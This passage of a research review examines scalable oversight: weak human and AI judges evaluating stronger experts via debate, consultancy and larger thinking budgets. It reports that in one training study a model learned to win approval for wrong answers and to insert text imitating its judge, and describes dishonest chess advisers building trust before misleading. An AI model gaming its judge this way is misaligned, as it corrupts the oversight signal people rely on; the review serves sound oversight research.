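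These experiments set the thinking times. Records of ordinary games would be harder to interpret, because players choose how long to think about each move. Russek et al. (2025) found that they spend longer on moves where further calculation is more valuable.

### Weak players with dishonest advisers

Finding a move is more like answering a question than evaluating an answer. Members of an online forum ran an experiment closer to evaluation, in which a weak player faced a computer opponent with advice from three stronger players. Two of the advisers were secretly trying to make the player lose. The player read all three advisers' arguments and chose each move.

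In the first game, a player rated roughly 700 points below the advisers won after about two and a half hours. But afterwards the player gave a 70% probability that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. The deceivers had mostly recommended good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust, and the computer later made several simple mistakes.

In the second game, a beginner lost after a little over two hours. At the decisive moment, a dishonest adviser recommended capturing a rook, and the honest adviser called this a horrible blunder. The beginner was afraid of running out of time and captured at once, which cost the queen. The beginner said afterwards that they had been sure this adviser was lying. The organiser blamed the lack of time, but the advisers had also struggled to discuss more than a move or two ahead with someone so inexperienced.

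Another member posted two positions with written arguments for different moves. A player rated about 1,450 on a chess website spent 20 to 25 minutes on the first position. They initially favoured the honest side, then switched to the weaker move because they couldn't check the honest side's long sequence of moves. The two moves were close in strength, and a much stronger player also chose the weaker one, so this error is not very informative.

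The same player could question both sides about the second position. The player became 75% confident in the dishonest side, chose the losing move it argued for, and thought more time could have raised their confidence to about 85%. After checking with a chess program, they wrote that they would never have found the refutation in a real game.

These are anecdotes, and two games can't show whether advice from mostly dishonest experts helps on average. But they also fit poorly with the simple explanation, because the whole position was visible and all the players except the beginner knew the rules well. A long sequence of chess moves resembles the physics arguments of 2019, in which one bad step made the conclusion wrong. Weaker players may follow every move and still miss the reply that refutes the sequence.

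### Weaknesses that most of the studies share

The experiments often have far fewer people than judgments. Bowman and colleagues report on four participants per task. If judges' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the average of four randomly chosen judges would have a margin of error of about ten points, even if each answered thousands of questions. This matters less when the same people work under both conditions, but it makes comparisons between studies unreliable. Michael and colleagues had more judges. In human debates, the better half were all at least 90% accurate, while the overall average was 84%. Their main test treats the debates as independent, although some were about the same story or even the same question.

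Researchers often keep the questions that non-experts get wrong, which can make extra time look useful when it isn't. For example, hurried readers might have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If five of them try each question and the researcher keeps only the questions that at most two get right, their average score on those questions will be 31%. Five new readers with the same time limit would average 50%. If the researcher gave the new readers more time and compared them with the original five, the measured effect of time would include 19 points that come entirely from the selection.

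Real questions differ in difficulty, so the error would usually be smaller. Michael and colleagues also required every untimed reader to have answered correctly, which makes experts look more accurate in the same way. Testing both time limits on new people after choosing the questions would fix this.

The table's two-option and four-option rows are only roughly comparable, even after the usual correction for guessing, because the correction doesn't account for how tempting the wrong options are. If a judge can rule out two of the three wrong options on a four-option question and guesses between the remaining two, the judge's corrected accuracy is 0.33. If the experimenter keeps only the right answer and one wrong option, corrected accuracy falls to zero when the judge can't rule out that wrong option and rises to 1 when the judge can, even though the judge knows the same amount in all three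 cases.

Judges in both Bowman's and Michael's experiments also learned the right answer after every question, unlike people who supervise an AI without an answer key. Michael and colleagues wanted judges to learn from their mistakes so that the results would be closer to what skilled people could achieve. Bowman and colleagues planned to have later participants practise on a different task instead, which would at least keep the answers to the main task hidden.

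None of these studies followed the same judges from minutes to days. Even Zhang and colleagues, who allowed up to 13 hours, did not compare that limit with a shorter one. Over several days, judges could take a course, work through exercises and sleep between sessions, so their progress in the first half hour may be a poor guide to what they could eventually learn.

Judges who studied for that long would also become less like non-experts. An employer might not mind, because forty hours of training adds only 2.4 minutes per answer for a judge who then evaluates a thousand answers in the same subject. An experiment on this would have to test judges on new questions at each stage, since people who see the same question again may remember their earlier research.

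## What the human results imply for AI judges given more computation

A company that trains AI models can use another model instead of a person to judge their answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as natural for a developer to use its previous model as the judge while training the next one. The judge would then usually be weaker than the model being trained. Making the judge more knowledgeable would take more training, but the developer can easily raise its thinking budget, which is the amount of computation or text it may use before giving a verdict. Developers usually count this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

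A weak model given a large thinking budget to judge a stronger model resembles a non-expert given plenty of time to judge an expert. If the analogy holds, a larger budget should help most when the judge has been given all the information it needs, and least when it lacks background knowledge.

### Why a thinking budget might work like time

An AI judge can read far more than a person would. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labeled records of AI agents working on a computer. Some records were hundreds of screenshots long, and each took a person 5 to 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read each one in a single request, for less than a dollar even at its highest reasoning setting. Other companies' models returned errors when given such large requests, so AI judges still have limits on what they can read.

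An AI judge also doesn't get tired, and a developer can make it keep going where some of Michael's judges stopped too early. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. Software adds the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning whenever the model tries to conclude before using its budget, and cuts the reasoning off when the budget runs out.

AI judges are much easier to study than people because an experimenter can give the same judge the same question with two different amounts of computation, without the first attempt affecting the second.

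### Why it might not

By thinking longer, a model can work out the consequences of what it has learned, such as whether a proof is valid, but it can't supply a date or a chemical property it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. For most of them, more computation did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce the number of invented facts. GPT-5 mini invented more facts when it thought for longer. The researchers attribute such increases largely to models attempting more questions.

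A model also builds on its own earlier text, so it may use a large token budget to justify an early mistake. It can even abandon a right answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* tested budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Beyond about 7,000, further thinking turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse, and this happened sooner on easier problems. The models were solving problems, not judging answers, but a judge could presumably abandon a right verdict in the same way. Forcing a judge to continue would then correct some hasty verdicts but overturn some correct ones.

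Two other differences between people and models could make the analogy too pessimistic or too optimistic. GPQA's non-experts had trained in other fields, whereas even a small language model has usually learned some chemistry, physics and biology. Extra thinking may help it combine things it half knows, which would be more like reading a textbook than guessing. But a judge trained on much the same text as the model it judges may share that model's misconceptions and so find its wrong answers convincing. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and the model it judged had similar designs and training data, and that people supervising a superhuman AI might make quite different mistakes.

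### The same kind of debate, judged by people and by models

Khan and colleagues also used language models as judges of their debates about stories. The percentages of right verdicts were as follows.

| Judge | Question and options only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| Person | 60 | 78 | 88 | not tested |

Debate closed about 62% of the gap between the unaided model and a model that could read the story. People were 12 points more accurate than the model both without help and with debate, so both gained equally from debate. Consultancy, however, raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by only six, which suggests that the model was much worse than people at resisting a one-sided case.

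The model had other weaknesses that more computation wouldn't obviously fix. It tended to favour answers based on their position in the transcript, so Khan and colleagues ran every debate twice, once in each order. They also limited the length of the arguments, because AI judges tend to prefer longer ones.

The advisers also used varying amounts of computation, writing more or fewer versions of each argument before a second model picked the most persuasive one. Writing more versions made the AI judge less accurate when the advisers were consultants and more accurate when they were debaters. A developer who gives the judge more computation may therefore gain little if a one-sided adviser also gets more.

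A larger experiment from the same year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, covered nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, logic and images. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine, even where it did little better than letting the judge answer alone. Neither more rounds nor letting the judge reason step by step made much difference.

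That last result seems to count against larger thinking budgets, but the judges were older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.5, which predate models trained specifically to reason at length. The researchers also suspected that the judges' training had prepared them better for answering questions than for judging debates.

### Short and long budgets for the same judge

More recent experiments give the same judge a small and a large token budget. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models decide whether another model's answer was correct, using at most 10 tokens or at most 8,192. Of the 13 models that could do both, eight were more accurate with the smaller budget in mathematics, and eight were more accurate with the larger one on general questions. Qwen3-4B improved from 71% to 95% with the larger budget on a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to.

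These results provide little evidence about expertise, because the judges could see the official answer. A judge of a mathematics answer mostly had to check whether two numbers matched, and a long analysis gave it more chances to make a mistake.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of Qwen3 model which of two responses was better, with reasoning switched on and off. The models were not shown an official answer. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on questions of knowledge and safety, and sometimes made the verdicts worse. In the cases they examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, and did harm when it led the judge to consider irrelevant matters.

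The results for mathematics and knowledge fit the human pattern. A mathematical solution contains most of what a judge needs to check it, while a factual claim often doesn't. The safety results fit less well, since a judge can usually see everything in a response that might make it unsafe. The difficulty with safety may be deciding which standard to apply.

Wang and colleagues tested the widest range of budgets, with three sizes of GPT-5.6 at six levels of reasoning. For each step in an agent's record, the judge had to identify the subgoal the agent was working towards and decide whether it was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. The table compares Luna, the smallest model, with Sol, the largest. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

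| Judgment | Luna, no reasoning | Luna, most reasoning | Sol, most reasoning | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal | 90.4 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasible | 58.9 | 58.9 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Made progress | 53.6 | 52.8 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completed | 81.2 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Average | 71.0 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 95.4 |

On average, extra reasoning closed 43% of the gap between Luna without reasoning and Sol with the most reasoning. It closed the whole gap in identifying subgoals and 92% of the gap in recognising completed ones, but none of the gap in judging feasibility or progress.

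With the most reasoning, Luna, the weaker judge, scored 93.3 on completion, while Sol, the stronger judge, scored only 67.8 without reasoning. On progress, however, Luna scored 52.8 and Sol 69.5. Judging all the records cost about $15 with Luna and $189 with Sol, so a developer who only needs to know which subgoals an agent completed could save a lot of money by using Luna with the most reasoning.

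The difference probably arises because a screenshot can show that a file exists or a setting has changed, while judging feasibility may require knowing what is in a menu the agent never opened. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are also more subjective. Human annotators agreed less often on these two, but still far more often than the models agreed with people.

Sol's feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9 with more reasoning. People had called the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% with the most reasoning. Perhaps more thinking gave it more chances to imagine how the agent could still succeed. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers scored feasibility only where the judge had identified the right subgoal, so the scores for different reasoning budgets cover slightly different sets of steps.

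A small increase in the budget can fail to improve the score, or even lower it. Terra, the middle-sized model, averaged 77.2 without reasoning, 75.6 with a little and 80.9 with the most. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports something similar for a small model choosing the best answer from a list. The first 256 tokens brought no significant gain because the model used them to restate the task. Above 512 tokens its accuracy rose steadily, reaching 94.8% at 4,096, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gain was on hard questions that required several steps. The hurried readers in the 2022 pilot also gained little from an extra half-minute, though their difficulty was finding the right passage.

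*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that changing the computation budget can reverse the ranking of two models. A claim that one model is the expert and the other the non-expert is therefore incomplete unless it specifies each model's budget.

### What a critic adds to a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether weak judges benefit from debate when they can see the whole task. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a puzzle made of coloured grids. In the debate condition, a copy of that model criticised or endorsed the answer. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the first model defended its answer without a critic. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct.

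| Stronger model and judge | Task | Judge's accuracy when solving the task alone | Gain from debate | Share of right verdicts that the judge had checked, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
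| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The gains are in points on the same kind of balanced score that Wang and colleagues used. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

In an online summary of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write that debate helped judges "above a capabilities threshold". They are more cautious in the paper itself. Judges that could solve only 13% and 29% of the puzzles benefited, while the two less capable programming judges did not, even though they could solve more than half of the programming problems. The threshold therefore can't be a fixed success rate on the task. The most capable of the three programming judges did benefit, but three cases are too few to locate a threshold.

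According to the paper, a judge benefits from a critic only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited and neither held for the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. All five pairs also consisted of models from the same family, so the experiment doesn't show how much a critic from another company would help.

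One programming problem shows why more computation may be a poor substitute for a critic. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, whose branches had a given total size. The program failed to reject some impossible totals. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem, tabulated its checks and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three points must have a total of at least five, so a total of three was impossible. The judge confirmed this and rejected the program. It might have found the flaw by itself with more thinking, but it could also have kept checking examples that the program handled correctly.

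In another case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, spent computation on a table that included this input, but filled in that entry using a special rule that was not in the program. The table therefore did not test the objection, which the judge confidently dismissed.

Later rounds made little difference in these debates. For the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Later rounds could help the human judges of debates about stories, because those judges depended on the debaters for new evidence. A judge who can see the whole program has less to gain from them.

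Rebuttals may matter more when the judge can't think for long. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the verdicts more reliable. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Letting the first model reply to the critic nearly made up for this judge's lost reasoning, but didn't help the normal judge. The judge's reasoning and the argument between the model and its critic thus seem to be partial substitutes, at least in mathematics.

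### Pooling, stopping early and long arguments

Pooling several verdicts helped Khan's human judges a great deal but has so far helped AI judges much less. Laddha and colleagues combined the verdicts of three small models chosen from the five best and gained only 0.06 points. Having models discuss and revise their verdicts lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried. Pooling may have helped little because different models made the same mistakes, but these judges were also already right almost 90% of the time and could see the official answer. Pooling might help more on harder judgments, as the 2022 assistant's gain from 20 chains of reasoning suggests.

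AI judges can stop early too. In the training runs without a critic, the judge used by Kenton and colleagues wrote about 3,000 words per verdict at first and 500 later, and its checks became more superficial. By then the model it judged had learned to insert text that imitated the judge. A judge given a large budget may not use all of it, and a model in training may learn to write answers that make the judge use less. Forcing the judge to continue might help, but the researchers did not try this.

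Whether AI judges become overconfident, as people did with an assistant, remains untested. The experiments with short and long budgets measured accuracy and cost, not how sure the judges were. They also didn't give an AI judge half an hour on the web with questions like GPQA's. That would be a better test of missing knowledge than letting the judge think without sources, because a search could supply facts the judge doesn't know.

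Long arguments with a single hidden flaw are another open case. An AI judge could have an advantage here because it could use a modest amount of computation to check all 1,024 steps of an argument that would take a person 34 hours. But even if it wrongly objected to only one sound step in a thousand, it would reject 64% of sound arguments of that length, since the chance of passing all 1,024 steps is 0.999^1024, or about 36%.

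More computation could correct an AI judge's false objections if they were random, because the judge could recheck each suspicious step and drop the objections that did not recur. Rechecking won't help if the judge misunderstands a step in the same way every time.
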